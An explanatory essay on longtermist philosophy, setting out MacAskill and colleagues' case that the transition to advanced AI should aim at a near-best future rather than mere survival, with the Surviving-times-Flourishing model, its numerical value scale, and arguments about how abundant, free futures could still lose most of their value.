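# Near-best futures as the standard of success for the transition to advanced AI

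## What it means to demand more than survival

People often judge the transition to advanced artificial intelligence by whether humanity survives the arrival of machines more capable than itself. Some philosophers think the transition succeeds only if it leads to a future close to the best one humanity could have reached. By that standard, a civilisation that survives, stays in charge of its machines and grows enormously rich could still fall far short. Unlike extinction, this failure could go unnoticed, because the people living in the lesser future might be safe, free and happy, and have no idea that something ten times better had been possible.

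MacAskill (2025) gives the fullest statement of this position in *Better Futures*. He distinguishes "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, from "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it. He thinks work on Flourishing is comparable in priority to work on Surviving, but he is not confident that it comes first.

### Some basic terms

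Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work people do, about as well as they do it. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. One possible route from AGI to superintelligence is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems that can do AI research help build better systems, which do better research, and decades of progress might fit into a few years. This period matters because choices made during it may last. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, suggest that after AGI the world could lock in a permanent global government, a legal status for digital beings, or a division of the resources of space.

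The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. A one-in-four chance of something worth 8, and otherwise nothing, has an expected value of 2. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* summarizes longtermism as the claim that what we ought to do depends mainly on how our actions might affect the very long-run future. It examines the objection that nobody may be able to predict those effects well enough for them to count.

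An existential catastrophe is an event that destroys nearly all of the future's potential value. Extinction is the obvious case, but people can survive an existential catastrophe. MacAskill and Assadi give the example of a superintelligence that seizes control and creates a future worth almost nothing, but conserves some humans much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

The last term comes from population ethics, the branch of moral philosophy that compares populations of different sizes. On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of the wellbeing of everyone in it, so adding a second population just as large and happy doubles the value. The astronomical numbers in the literature come from this view. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, estimates that a billion people living on Earth for a billion years would amount to at least 10¹⁶ lives of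 normal length. If future minds run mostly on computers spread through space, his lower bound rises to 10⁵² lives. On the total view, which many people reject, the value of a delightful society confined to one planet is negligible by comparison.

### How a future gets a number

To claim that one future has "a tenth of the value" of another, you need a scale. Moorhouse and MacAskill assign 0 to extinction, which they define as the human population falling to zero with no morally valuable successor, and 1 to a best feasible future. They value every other future by comparing it with a gamble between those two.

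Take some future *F* that is better than extinction, and suppose we could have it for certain. Set against it a gamble that yields a best feasible future (*B*) with probability *p* and extinction (*E*) otherwise. When *p* is close to 1 the gamble is better, and when *p* is close to 0 the guarantee is better. Somewhere between lies a *p* at which the two are exactly as good as each other, and that *p* is the value of *F*:

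*v*(*F*) = *p* if and only if *F* ∼ (*p* chance of *B*, 1 − *p* chance of *E*)

where ∼ means "is exactly as good as". So if a pleasant, modest world is exactly as good as a 30 per cent chance of the best feasible future with a 70 per cent chance of extinction, that world is worth 0.3.

On this scale, an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction has an expected value of 0.5, so it is better than any future worth less than 0.5, however agreeable that future sounds. Saying that an ordinary good future would have "ten per cent of our potential" is therefore a very strong claim. It implies that even a gamble with an 85 per cent chance of extinction and a 15 per cent chance of the best feasible future would be better, since 0.15 is more than 0.1.

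On this scale, a near-best future, or eutopia, has at least 90 per cent of the value of a best feasible one, and a mostly-great future has at least 50 per cent. Neither threshold marks a jump in value, so going from 0.10 to 0.20 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that if most achievable futures fall short of mostly great, we should prefer a 60–40 gamble between eutopia and extinction to a guarantee of many futures that seem truly wonderful. (The odds are 60–40 because a eutopia may be worth only 0.9, which gives the gamble an expected value of 0.54, just above the mostly-great threshold.) They grant that this is not intuitively obvious but argue for it.

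MacAskill and Assadi test ordinary intuitions with "common-sense utopia", a safe, free and abundant society of a hundred billion happy people. Their common-sense judgment is that a guarantee of this society beats a gamble with a 0.1 per cent chance of any possible future, however good, and a 99.9 per cent risk of painless extinction. This shows only that the society is worth more than 0.001 on a scale where extinction is 0 and the best possible future is 1. To call it mostly great, you would have to turn down the gamble even when the risk of extinction was 50 per cent, and to call it near-best, you would have to turn it down when the risk was barely 10 per cent. Intuitions are much less steady in that range, which is where the argument about ambition takes place.

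Moorhouse and MacAskill define the "best feasible" future, which has a value of 1, as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, rather than the best future imaginable. Only one future in ten thousand, weighted by probability, is as good or better. The probabilities are those of an observer who is far better informed than we are but still cannot foresee how chaotic processes will turn out. If they were the reader's own, nobody could ever discover that they had been wrong about how good the best feasible future is. The benchmark is also held fixed, since otherwise an action that improved every possible future would raise the benchmark too. One awkward result is that if extremely good futures have less than a one-in-ten-thousand chance, they lie above the benchmark. A more ordinary future then gets the value 1, and ordinary futures score higher as a result.

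The scale also runs below zero. If extinction is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and some terrible one, the terrible one is worth −1. Each moral view has its own scale, so a future worth 0.95 to someone who cares about freedom and comfort may be worth almost nothing to someone who holds the total view.

### What the scale assumes

The gamble test works only if "better than" behaves in an orderly way. Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow the conditions from a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, which normally applies to one person's preferences, and apply them to impartial judgements about which prospects are better:

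- Completeness: of any two prospects, one is better or they are equally good.
- Transitivity: if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, then *A* is better than *C*.
- Continuity: if *A* is better than *B* and *B* is better than *C*, some gamble between *A* and *C* is exactly as good as *B*. Without this, the *p* in the test might not exist.
- Independence: mixing the same chance of some third outcome into two prospects does not change which is better. If *A* beats *B*, then a coin flip between *A* and extinction beats a coin flip between *B* and extinction.

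Given all four, the theorem implies that numbers can represent the ranking so that the better prospect always has the higher expected value. We then only need to choose the zero and the unit, as Celsius did using the freezing and boiling points of water.

Completeness, the assumption that any two futures can be compared in value, is the easiest to doubt. A small civilisation of great artists and a vast one of contented gardeners, for example, may not be comparable. Moorhouse and MacAskill call the assumption "very substantive" and mostly set aside views that reject it, without calling those views unreasonable.

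The method's numbers reflect both how good a future is and how much risk a moral view allows for the sake of something better. On a view strongly averse to gambling with extinction, a pleasant world might be as good as a gamble with a 95 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 5 per cent chance of extinction. The pleasant world would then be worth 0.95, which is already near-best. This kind of caution makes the demand for more than survival easier to satisfy. Other kinds violate the independence condition and cannot be represented on the scale. Two people who disagree about whether a modest utopia is worth 0.1 or 0.9 may therefore agree about what life in it would be like.

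Calling the coin flip the better prospect means that an impartial well-wisher should hope for it, but leaves open whether anyone may flip the coin. Moorhouse and MacAskill note that someone could hope for the gamble and still think it very wrong to take large risks on behalf of other people.

### Where the idea comes from

Concern for more than survival is older than the recent essays. In 1984 the philosopher Derek Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and one that kills everybody. He argued that the difference between the two wars is much greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the second war destroys the rest of human history. His argument supports survival, but it depends on how good the rest of history might be.

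Bostrom, who quotes Parfit's case, made the quality of the future part of his definition of existential risk in 2013. He sorts existential risks into four classes: human extinction, permanent stagnation below the highest feasible level of technology, "flawed realisation", and ruin after a good start. In a flawed realisation, humanity reaches technological maturity in a way that is "dismally and irremediably flawed", meaning that it achieves only a small part of the value it could have had and cannot feasibly correct this afterwards. One of his examples is a rich and capable civilisation of machines that lack consciousness, so nobody enjoys the wealth. Another has vast numbers of very happy minds but lacks some crucial ingredient. He also imagines a perfectly reliable genie offering humanity any future it likes, and humanity picking a dismally flawed one because it looked the most desirable.

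Later writers mainly added attention to the middle of the scale. Under Bostrom's rule of thumb, Maxipok, altruists should maximise the chance of an "OK" outcome, meaning any that avoids existential catastrophe. The rule does not distinguish a future worth 0.5 from one worth 0.95, and Bostrom never puts a number on "a small part". A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that lock-ins which confine humanity to less than 10 per cent of the achievable value would be existential catastrophes. If so, some of the dispute is about words. The commenter would call a future worth 0.05 a catastrophe, while MacAskill, who keeps the term for near-total loss, might count it as poor Flourishing. A real disagreement remains about futures worth well above zero and well below one.

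Beckstead's *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) argues that the general trajectory along which our descendants develop matters most from a global perspective. A trajectory is a rough summary of how the world unfolds, such as a set of graphs of wealth, technology and happiness over time. Preventing an existential catastrophe changes the trajectory drastically, but smaller changes are possible. For example, teaching the next generation slightly better moral values might improve the whole future by some fraction without making extinction any less likely. A companion post, *A proposed adjustment to the astronomical waste argument*, concludes that Bostrom's case for humanity's long-term potential does not single out reducing existential risk as the priority. Beckstead called his own arguments highly speculative, and thought that reducing existential risk might still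 be the most attractive option, partly because it does not depend on knowing much about the far future.

In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015) define a positive counterpart to existential catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime taking over the world, with only a slight chance that humanity will ever escape. They argue that it would be odd to say either that humanity has permanently lost its potential or that it hasn't, because potential is not all-or-nothing. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Its counterpart, an "existential eucatastrophe", is an event after which there is much more expected value than before. The origin of life may have been one. Existential hope is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

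In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord returned to the language of potential, defining an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *Are existential risks just about humanity*, a commentary on the book, ended by asking what happens if humanity keeps its potential but does not use it well. MacAskill's *What We Owe the Future* (2022) covered both concerns for general readers, discussing changes to civilisation's values alongside extinction and collapse. The *Better Futures* essays of August 2025 then focused on the quality of the surviving future. In January 2026, MacAskill's essay on viatopia proposed an intermediate goal, a society on track for a near-best future. He does not claim to know what that future looks like, and thinks that committing to a particular vision now would be a great mistake.

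### Why it needs neither consequentialism nor moral realism

Although MacAskill's position is framed in terms of value and gambles, it does not assume utilitarianism or any other form of consequentialism, the view that whether an act is right depends wholly on the value of its outcomes. It requires only that outcomes can be better or worse and that this counts for something. A person can accept the scale and still hold that nobody may lie, kill or seize power to bring about a better outcome. Beckstead defends his own thesis in the same way, quoting John Rawls: "All ethical doctrines worth our attention take consequences into account in judging rightness."

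A few philosophers reject the idea of impartially better outcomes. MacAskill accepts that his essays may not interest them much, but suspects they will need some substitute for it, if only to explain why a future with a trillion tortured people is worse than one with a billion mildly unhappy people. He also sets aside whether a great future has to come about by a just or legitimate process. This omission is larger than it looks, since for many non-consequentialists the process would matter most.

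Moral views outside consequentialism also give more support to survival than to the higher standard. Bostrom lists several reasons to prevent existential catastrophe that do not depend on adding up wellbeing, including a duty to pass on what our ancestors left us and Robert Adams's idea of loyalty to humanity's future as a shared project. These are clear reasons not to let humanity die out. Adams's project includes the hope of a more just and peaceful society, but loyalty to it hardly settles whether half of the best feasible value would be enough. MacAskill himself says that special obligations to people alive now generally favour work on survival.

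Moral realism is the view that there are facts about value that don't depend on what anyone thinks. MacAskill's references to the "correct" moral view often sound realist, but he says an antirealist can read the phrase as the preferences one would have after some ideal process of reflection. Someone who doesn't believe in moral facts can therefore still fear that the future will lack most of what they would care about on reflection, and the gamble test works the same way on those preferences. The choice between realism and antirealism may matter more for whether people will come to agree. A realist thinks there is one correct scale of value for everyone to find, whereas two antirealists could reflect for as long as they liked and still end up with different scales.

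## The arithmetic of survival and quality

MacAskill's case for working on the quality of the future rests on approximating the future's expected value as Surviving (*S*) times Flourishing (*F*). If *F* is much further from its ceiling than *S* is, there is more to gain by raising *F*. He and Philip Trammell set out this argument in Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), a supplement to his essays.

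### From the value of the future to S × F

MacAskill and Trammell define value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. An action affects what happens before 2100 and what happens afterwards. Longtermists think the second part dominates, so the model drops the first. What remains splits according to whether we survive this century:

EV(future) = P(survive) × EV(future | survive) + P(don't survive) × EV(future | don't survive)

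The vertical bar means "given that". Not surviving means, by definition, getting locked into a future worth nothing, so the second product is zero.

Surviving until 2100 does little for the far future if everyone dies in 2300. MacAskill and Trammell therefore split the first product again, into worlds that last through later centuries (for a billion years, say) and worlds that don't, and count the second kind as worth roughly nothing. That leaves three numbers to multiply: the chance of surviving this century, the chance of surviving later centuries if we survive this one, and the value of the future if we survive both. They assume that nothing we do now affects the second of these. It then scales the value of every option equally and can't change which is best, so they drop it too.

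The last step deals with AI takeover. A future run by a misaligned AI, one whose goals differ from those people meant it to have, is unlikely to be worth exactly zero. If only exact zeros counted as failing to survive, most work on preventing takeover would count as work on Flourishing. So MacAskill and Trammell count any outcome within 0.1 percentage points of zero as not surviving. The result is

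EV(future) ≈ *S* × *F*

Holding later survival constant is the weakest of these steps. In the comments on MacAskill's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?* (2025), the forum post that announced the essays, one reader objected that we need a lasting reduction in risk, not just one safe century. MacAskill replied that high risk in later centuries lowers the value of work on Survival and work on Flourishing equally. He added that ways of reducing later risk, such as wiser collective decisions, look more like work on Flourishing. Another reader offered settling other planets as a counterexample, since it would make later extinction less likely without making anybody wiser.

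### What the numbers imply

MacAskill's main example sets *S* at 0.8 and *F* at 0.1, which he says is close to his own view.

| | *S* | *F* | *S* × *F* | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As things stand | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 | |
| All risk to survival removed | 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| Quality raised to the best feasible | 0.8 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.72 |

The second gain is 36 times the first. Removing all the risk is worth (1 − *S*)*F* and closing the whole gap in quality is worth *S*(1 − *F*), so the general ratio is

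*S*(1 − *F*) / ((1 − *S*)*F*)

The ratio is 361 for *S* = 0.95 and *F* = 0.05, and 9,801 for *S* = 0.99 and *F* = 0.01. MacAskill and Trammell's most cautious pair, 0.65 and 0.5, gives only 1.9. The ratio is 1 when *S* and *F* are equal, so the argument about scale holds whenever *S* is higher than *F*.

A small improvement in quality can add as much value as eliminating every threat to survival. If *S* stays at 0.8 while *F* rises from 10 to 12.5 per cent, their product rises from 0.08 to 0.10, the same as if *S* had risen to 1. With these inputs, work on survival can make the future at most 1.25 times as valuable, whereas work on quality could in principle make it ten times as valuable.

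The very large ratios depend partly on the unit of comparison. If we raise each factor by one percentage point, the gain from *F* is 8 times the gain from *S* in the main example, and 99 times in the extreme one, instead of 9,801. The larger figures come from cutting each shortfall by the same proportion. When *S* is 0.99 and *F* is 0.01, cutting each shortfall by 1 per cent raises *S* by 0.01 percentage points and *F* by 0.99. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the proportional version because it fits a standard way of comparing problems. They settle on a scale about 100 times larger for quality than for survival. But the ratio doesn't account for difficulty, and raising *F* by a full point may be much harder than raising *S* by a hundredth of a point.

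### Where S and F come from

For *S*, the announcement post cites three estimates of the risk this century: about 4 per cent for extinction on the forecasting site Metaculus, 1 per cent for extinction in a survey of superforecasters (people with unusually good forecasting records), and 16 per cent for existential catastrophe from Toby Ord. The first two cover only extinction, whereas 1 − *S* also includes worlds in which a worthless AI takes over and keeps some people alive. Ord's figure covers the right kind of event, but it is one person's judgement from 2020.

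Some readers thought all of these estimates were too low. In the discussion of the same post on LessWrong, a forum with many AI safety researchers, one argued that forecasters have spent little time on AI alignment, that people who study it closely tend to become more pessimistic, and that a detailed analysis doesn't support estimates below 10 per cent. On the Effective Altruism Forum, others answered that pessimists are more likely to enter the field. MacAskill said he hadn't meant to put much weight on the superforecasters. His own figure for the risk of a near-zero future is a little under 20 per cent.

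Individual estimates vary a lot even when people start from the same argument. *My take on What We Owe the Future*, a review of MacAskill's 2022 book, put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI takeover by 2100 at about 35 per cent. Its author broadly accepted the reasoning of a report by Carlsmith, who had originally estimated 5 per cent.

The next table runs these figures through the formula, treating each as if it were the whole risk to survival.

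| Chance of not surviving | Source | Ratio if *F* = 0.1 | Ratio if *F* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Superforecasters, extinction only | 891 | 99 |
| 4% | Metaculus, extinction only | 216 | 24 |
| 16% | Ord | 47 | 5.3 |
| 20% | MacAskill's example | 36 | 4 |
| 35% | *My take on What We Owe the Future*, AI takeover only | 17 | 1.9 |
| 90% | Break-even point if *F* = 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

So MacAskill is right that a fairly pessimistic person can accept the argument about scale. If *F* is 10 per cent, the argument holds as long as the risk is below 90 per cent.

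MacAskill bases his estimate of *F* on philosophical arguments rather than surveys or track records. He argues that great futures are a narrow target and that people probably won't aim at it well enough to hit it. He puts *F* at 10 per cent or less, and the supplement's tables use values from 1 to 50 per cent. Because *F* is an average, very different sets of possible futures can give the same value. It comes to about 10 per cent if every surviving future is worth 0.1, and also if 9 per cent of them are worth 1 and the rest are worth 0.01. In the first case we might look for modest improvements to the future we expect, while in the second almost all the value lies in the chance of a great future.

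### Is the gap worth working on?

A large gap is worth working on only if effort can narrow it. MacAskill and Trammell use a framework common among effective altruists, which judges a problem by its scale, its neglectedness (how little others are doing about it), and its tractability (how far extra work would help).

On neglectedness, MacAskill and Trammell point out that most people strongly want to avoid dying. The US government values a statistical life at about $10 million. At that rate, Americans together should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1% chance of a catastrophe that kills them all. Nobody expects the country to spend that much, but some of the demand should appear as the dangers become obvious. There is no comparable demand for things like making good use of other solar systems. MacAskill and Trammell guess that quality is 10 to 100 times more neglected than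 survival.

I think this leans too heavily on self-interest.

A commenter on the announcement post argued that an AI company that holds back can't stop its rivals from going ahead, so each may take a risk that all would rather avoid. MacAskill somewhat disagreed but called this plausible. If the commenter is right, survival could stay neglected even after the danger is widely known.

MacAskill and Trammell think that if their case fails, it probably fails on tractability, for several reasons:

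- It is easier to tell people about a danger they already fear than to make them care about something new. Some may actively resist, for example if giving AI systems welfare rights would cost them something.
- A single company or foundation can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research. Rules for AI rights or space usually need governments to agree.
- Some of the problems arise late in an intelligence explosion, when early work may be irrelevant and there will be far more AI labour to put towards them.
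- New fields take years to pay off. Work in the most neglected areas looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

Their main reply is that work on AI takeover also looked hopelessly speculative a decade or so ago, with almost nowhere to work or donate. Research and new organisations then made that field tractable. They expect the same could happen here. This is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the people citing it were part of that field.

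They guess that quality is 10 to 100 times less tractable, which roughly cancels its advantage in neglectedness but leaves the factor of 100 for scale. Taken literally, their guesses make quality 10 to 1,000 times as high a priority as survival, yet they conclude only that it is "at least in the same ballpark". That modest conclusion seems wise, given how rough the inputs are. *The Case For Trying To Make Good Futures Better*, an essay defending the series, goes further and says that extra work on improving good futures is more valuable than extra work on existential risk.

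### Which worlds need saving

The product *S* × *F* treats the two factors as separate, but they may be correlated. *Which World Gets Saved* (Trammell 2018) points out that the value of the future given that we have just averted a catastrophe may differ from its value in general. Suppose we don't know whether humans can become permanently peaceful or will always relapse into war and mass torture. An asteroid threatens both kinds of world equally. Nuclear war mostly threatens the violent kind, so preventing it disproportionately saves violent worlds. If those worlds are bad enough, Trammell wrote, the risk of war is protective, because war could end them before something worse happens.

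The supplement gives an example in which the world is equally likely to be well run, with *F* at 19 per cent and a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, or badly run, with *F* at 1 per cent and a 38 per cent risk. On average, *F* is 10 per cent and the risk is 20 per cent, as in the main example. If we learn that a catastrophe would have happened had we not stopped it, the chance that we live in the badly run world rises to 0.19/0.20, or 95 per cent. The expected value of the future we saved then falls to 1.9 per cent, so preventing the catastrophe was worth about a fifth of what it seemed to be.

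The correlation also increases the advantage of raising quality over removing risk. In this two-state world, removing all risk adds 0.0038 to expected value instead of 0.02, while raising quality to its ceiling in both states adds about 0.70. The gain from quality is therefore roughly 185 times the gain from removing risk, up from 36 times.

Whether real risks follow this pattern depends on what causes them. One commenter on Trammell's post noted that many catastrophes would be accidents, which reveal little about whether people are violent. Another suggested that if behaviour depends heavily on circumstances, a leader who nearly starts a nuclear war tells us little about how people will behave in the long run. A reader of the 2025 announcement argued that competition between companies and countries makes AI dangerous but has also driven much of human progress, so the worlds at risk might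 be unusually good ones. MacAskill agreed that competition had driven progress in the past but doubted that this would hold in a world with AGI. He also said that if your action made the difference, nobody else had dealt with the problem, which suggests a fairly messed-up world.

MacAskill and Trammell offer a counterexample. If algorithms can get far more out of a given amount of computation than we now suppose, AI will become dangerous faster, but a surviving civilisation could also create more value with the same computers. Preventing a takeover would then be evidence of a richer future. They think the pessimistic correlation is stronger but call the matter debatable. The fivefold discount is best read as illustrating how large the effect could be.

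### Takeovers on both sides of the line

Under the 0.1-point rule, a classic AI takeover counts as a failure to survive, but some other takeovers count as survival. A takeover that leads to a future worth 0.0005 is a failure to survive, while one that leads to a future worth 0.005 is survival in the model's sense, even if every human is dead. A takeover by an AI that filled the galaxy with suffering would also count as survival, because the value of that future would be far from zero.

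The ratio depends on which futures count as survival. Suppose half of the 20 per cent risk in the main example consists of takeovers worth 0.005 each. Counting those takeovers as survival raises *S* to 0.9 and lowers *F* to about 0.089. The ratio then rises from 36 to about 92, although the possible futures and their probabilities are the same. MacAskill and Trammell admit that the classification can be unintuitive. They considered separating human-controlled futures from the rest but found that boundary too blurry, and they also think some people should be working to improve the futures in which humans lose control.

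The calculation also changes if our descendants take resources that an alien civilisation would otherwise have used well, because the aliens' loss counts against us. Suppose we expect to create 10 of a possible 100 units of value, and displace 2.5 units of alien value either way. Then we contribute 7.5 out of 97.5, and *F* falls from 10 to 7.7 per cent. By the same reasoning, an AI that spreads worthless structures through space has strongly negative value, which would move it out of the near-zero category and into Flourishing. To avoid winning the argument by relabelling, MacAskill and Trammell measure value in this comparison from a baseline in which such an AI takes over.

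People who think survival is very unlikely face a different difficulty. *Focusing on flourishing even when survival is unlikely* considers a 99 per cent chance of extinction. Work on quality could still be worth more than work on survival if it made surviving futures 100 times better, but it would have to improve futures that are very hard to foresee. If we expect to die, the worlds where we live are probably strange ones, where, say, terrorists have destroyed the data centres or a small group has used AI to stage a coup. These worlds also differ, so the same action may help in one and do harm in another. Giving governments more power over AI companies might be good if we survived because governments were unexpectedly sensible, but bad if we survived because they blundered into a war that halted AI development. The upheaval that saved us might also undo any policy we had put in place beforehand.

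### If the future could be worse than extinction

MacAskill and Trammell assume that *F* is positive. If it is negative, a higher chance of survival makes the future worse in the model. With *F* at −0.1 and *S* at 0.8, the future is worth −0.08, and removing all risk lowers that to −0.1. Even if *F* is positive on average, the selection effect Trammell describes could make it negative in the worlds that our efforts save, a possibility the supplement acknowledges.

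An earlier model of Ord's multiplied the average value of humanity's future by its duration. In comments on that model, MacAskill noted that the average could lie anywhere from 100 to −100 per cent. The *Better Futures* essays mostly set aside the negative half of that range. In the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, Moorhouse explained that he and MacAskill did this to keep the argument focused, not because they thought negative futures were very unlikely or unworthy of attention.

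There are reasons to take the risk of a bad future seriously. *The Future Might Not Be So Great* questions whether past progress is good evidence of a happy future, noting that Americans' reported happiness has barely changed since 1972, apart from a dip during the pandemic. Readers of the announcement post raised the suffering of wild animals and of digital minds that people might create to use. MacAskill agreed that the risk of a bad future was part of his motivation for working on Flourishing. He expects wild animals to be a tiny part of the future population, because the Sun gives out about 2 billion times as much energy as reaches Earth and digital minds could run on the rest. That answers the worry about animals but makes the treatment of digital minds more important.

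For people who prioritize preventing vast suffering, *F* can be negative even in a mostly happy future. Vinding, in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, argues that imposing extreme suffering for the sake of extreme pleasure is far worse than imposing something merely unpleasant for the sake of something pleasant. A future with 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering has a value of 95 if both count equally, 50 if suffering counts ten times as much, and −400 if it counts a hundred times as much.

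MacAskill replies that the series doesn't oppose work on such risks, which affect *F* in the model, and that under some values this work might be the top priority. In draft work that allows for uncertainty between moral views, he estimates that bads like suffering deserve about 4 to 10 times the weight of goods like happiness. He also expects people to miss chances to create good things more often than they create bad ones, and he thinks astronomical suffering is hard to reduce in practice. He therefore suspects that pursuing the upside matters more, though he is "far from certain". Someone who shares Vinding's view has little reason to accept a weight of 4 to 10, because it comes from averaging over moral views which that person rejects.

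## How an abundant and free future could lose most of its value

MacAskill puts *F* at 10 per cent or less, which is surprisingly low for a measure that leaves out extinction and worthless AI takeovers. At that figure, a typical surviving future misses most of the value it could have had, even though people already work hard to avoid war, poverty and tyranny. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue in *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) that this is because a society can get almost everything right and still lose most of the available value through one mistake.

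### Fragile values and hidden wrongs

The best-known early statement of this idea is *Value is Fragile* (2009), a blog post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the first writers on the dangers of AI. He imagines minds that inherit nearly all of human morality but lack one part of it. A mind without boredom finds one excellent experience and replays it forever. Another mind doesn't care whether its feelings are about anything real, so it enjoys the sense of having made a discovery or found a lover when it has done neither. A third places no value on conscious experience, and makes real discoveries with nobody there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky doesn't know whether such a mind is possible. He thinks each of these futures would be worth almost nothing. He claims that there is more than one value whose omission would have this result, but not that every omission would.

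He expects such omissions because he thinks human boredom, our appetite for novelty for its own sake, is an accident of evolution and doesn't come automatically with intelligence. Any capable agent has to explore its options for a while, but most possible agents would explore only as much as was efficient, then repeat the best option they had found forever.

Yudkowsky mostly states his conclusion and relies on his earlier posts to defend it. In his examples, one mind with a fixed goal also controls everything, so there is nobody to object. In a human society, someone would presumably get bored and object. A companion post, *In Praise of Boredom*, lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the qualities whose loss would remove most of the future's expected value. It adds that we might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only those few. On that account, most of the value depends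 on a few qualities, and changes to other qualities would matter much less.

The philosopher Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, raises a similar worry about ordinary societies, including our own. He first argues from history that nearly every past society did terrible things while thinking well of itself. The Romans, for example, congratulated themselves on abolishing human sacrifice but went on crucifying people and keeping slaves. It would be odd if our generation were the first without such blind spots.

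His other argument is that there are many ways to go wrong. A society can be mistaken about who has moral standing, what harms them, what people owe each other, or how to respond to injustice. If you are 95 per cent confident, on each of 15 independent questions, that your society is not making a catastrophic mistake, you should be only about 46 per cent confident (0.95¹⁵) that it is making none. Caution doesn't help much, because many possible mistakes lie in opposite directions. A country can punish criminals too harshly or too leniently, and it can fight too many foreign wars or too few.

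The 46 per cent figure depends heavily on the assumption of 95 per cent confidence on each question. At 99 per cent confidence, the chance of no catastrophe is 86 per cent. Williams thinks his figures are conservative, because a full list would have well over 15 items and some would deserve more than a 5 per cent chance of error.

Williams's argument has a bigger gap when applied to the far future. He is concerned with serious wrongdoing that victimises something like a million people a year. In a civilisation of a hundred billion, wrongdoing on that scale would be horrifying but might barely change the civilisation's total value. So his argument makes it likely that a future society would have a grave flaw, but it doesn't show that the flaw would destroy most of the value the society could have achieved.

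Moorhouse and MacAskill borrow his phrase but define a moral catastrophe by how much value is lost rather than by guilt. They think we are in one now. Farms keep tens of billions of animals in misery every year, and that suffering may outweigh most or all of the gains in human wellbeing over recent centuries. Religious conservatives object to widespread unbelief and falling marriage rates, socialists to extreme inequality, and opponents of abortion to over 70 million abortions a year. These people can't all be right, but few of them would say the present world is close to as good as it could be.

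### A society with no obvious flaws

Technology may solve most of these problems. Rich societies with good substitutes for meat may stop farming animals, and poverty may end. We need an example in which the familiar problems are already gone to test whether value is still fragile without them, and common-sense utopia provides one.

In Moorhouse and MacAskill's full description, the hundred billion happy people can live on Earth or beyond it. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and join any groups and cultures they like. Science keeps advancing without endangering anyone. Bargaining has replaced war, Earth is a natural paradise again, and animals and digital beings suffer very little.

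Moorhouse and MacAskill use the name "easygoing liberalism" for the view that an abundant and free future is more or less the goal, since people would be living the lives they want and it isn't for us to be picky about what they choose. They find this view appealing. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a forum summary of the essay, MacAskill and finm (2025; finm is Moorhouse's username) report that their intuitions strongly favour a guarantee of common-sense utopia over a 10 per cent chance of a truly best-case future with a 90 per cent chance of extinction. They conclude that those intuitions are wrong. To persuade anyone else, they have to identify something important that could be missing from a society whose members have no complaints.

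### What could be missing

The most obvious way is by staying small. On the total view, a society confined to one planet loses almost all the value it could have had. Nobody in it would feel that loss, because adding more happy people does nothing for the people already there. Someone who cares about how well lives go, but not how many there are, would see nothing wrong with such a society.

Even a huge civilisation could have the wrong mix of people. Suppose the same resources can support either 10 billion people with a lifetime wellbeing of 100 each, or a trillion people with 10 each. On the total view, which adds up everyone's wellbeing, the larger population is ten times better, at 10 trillion units against 1 trillion. Critical-level views count only the wellbeing above some positive threshold and subtract any shortfall below it. With a threshold of 12, the smaller population scores 880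 billion and the larger one scores minus 2 trillion, so on this view it would be better if those trillion people had never existed. Short lives can also fall below the threshold. A future full of happy digital workers, each of which runs for one task and then shuts down, could be very good on the total view and worse than nothing on a critical-level view. Philosophers are unlikely to find a theory that pleases everyone, because proofs show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy all of a set of principles that seem obvious.

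Digital beings raise a separate question about rights. Common-sense utopia rules out most of their suffering but leaves open whether humans own them. If humans do, digital beings might have lives that are tolerable but much worse than they could have been. Some philosophers would object to owning them even if they were content and wanted to do their work. If death is bad in itself, shutting down billions of them would also be a disaster. People who think software can't have interests would reject all of these concerns.

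Giving digital beings full rights is also risky, because they could multiply much faster than humans, become the large majority of voters and end up running nearly everything. People who think human values are distinctively important might see that as the loss of almost everything worthwhile, but those who think it doesn't matter what a flourishing mind is made of could be quite happy with a digital majority, provided it governed well.

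A future's value also depends on what makes a life go well. Hedonists think it is only the quality of conscious experience. On the objective list view, things like knowledge, friendship and beauty also count in themselves, and preference-satisfactionists think wellbeing is getting what you want. Today the three theories mostly recommend the same things, since money, health and education improve lives on all of them. A civilisation that can design minds could create lives that the theories value very differently. It might fill space with what Moorhouse and MacAskill call "happiness machines", beings in constant bliss with no real autonomy or growth. A hedonist might think this close to ideal, while a believer in the objective list might think it had lost almost everything. If people filled space with rich lives of striving and friendship instead, the hedonist would see an enormous waste. Yudkowsky's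 example of the mind with unreal feelings depends on the same dispute, because a committed hedonist wouldn't agree that its future was worthless.

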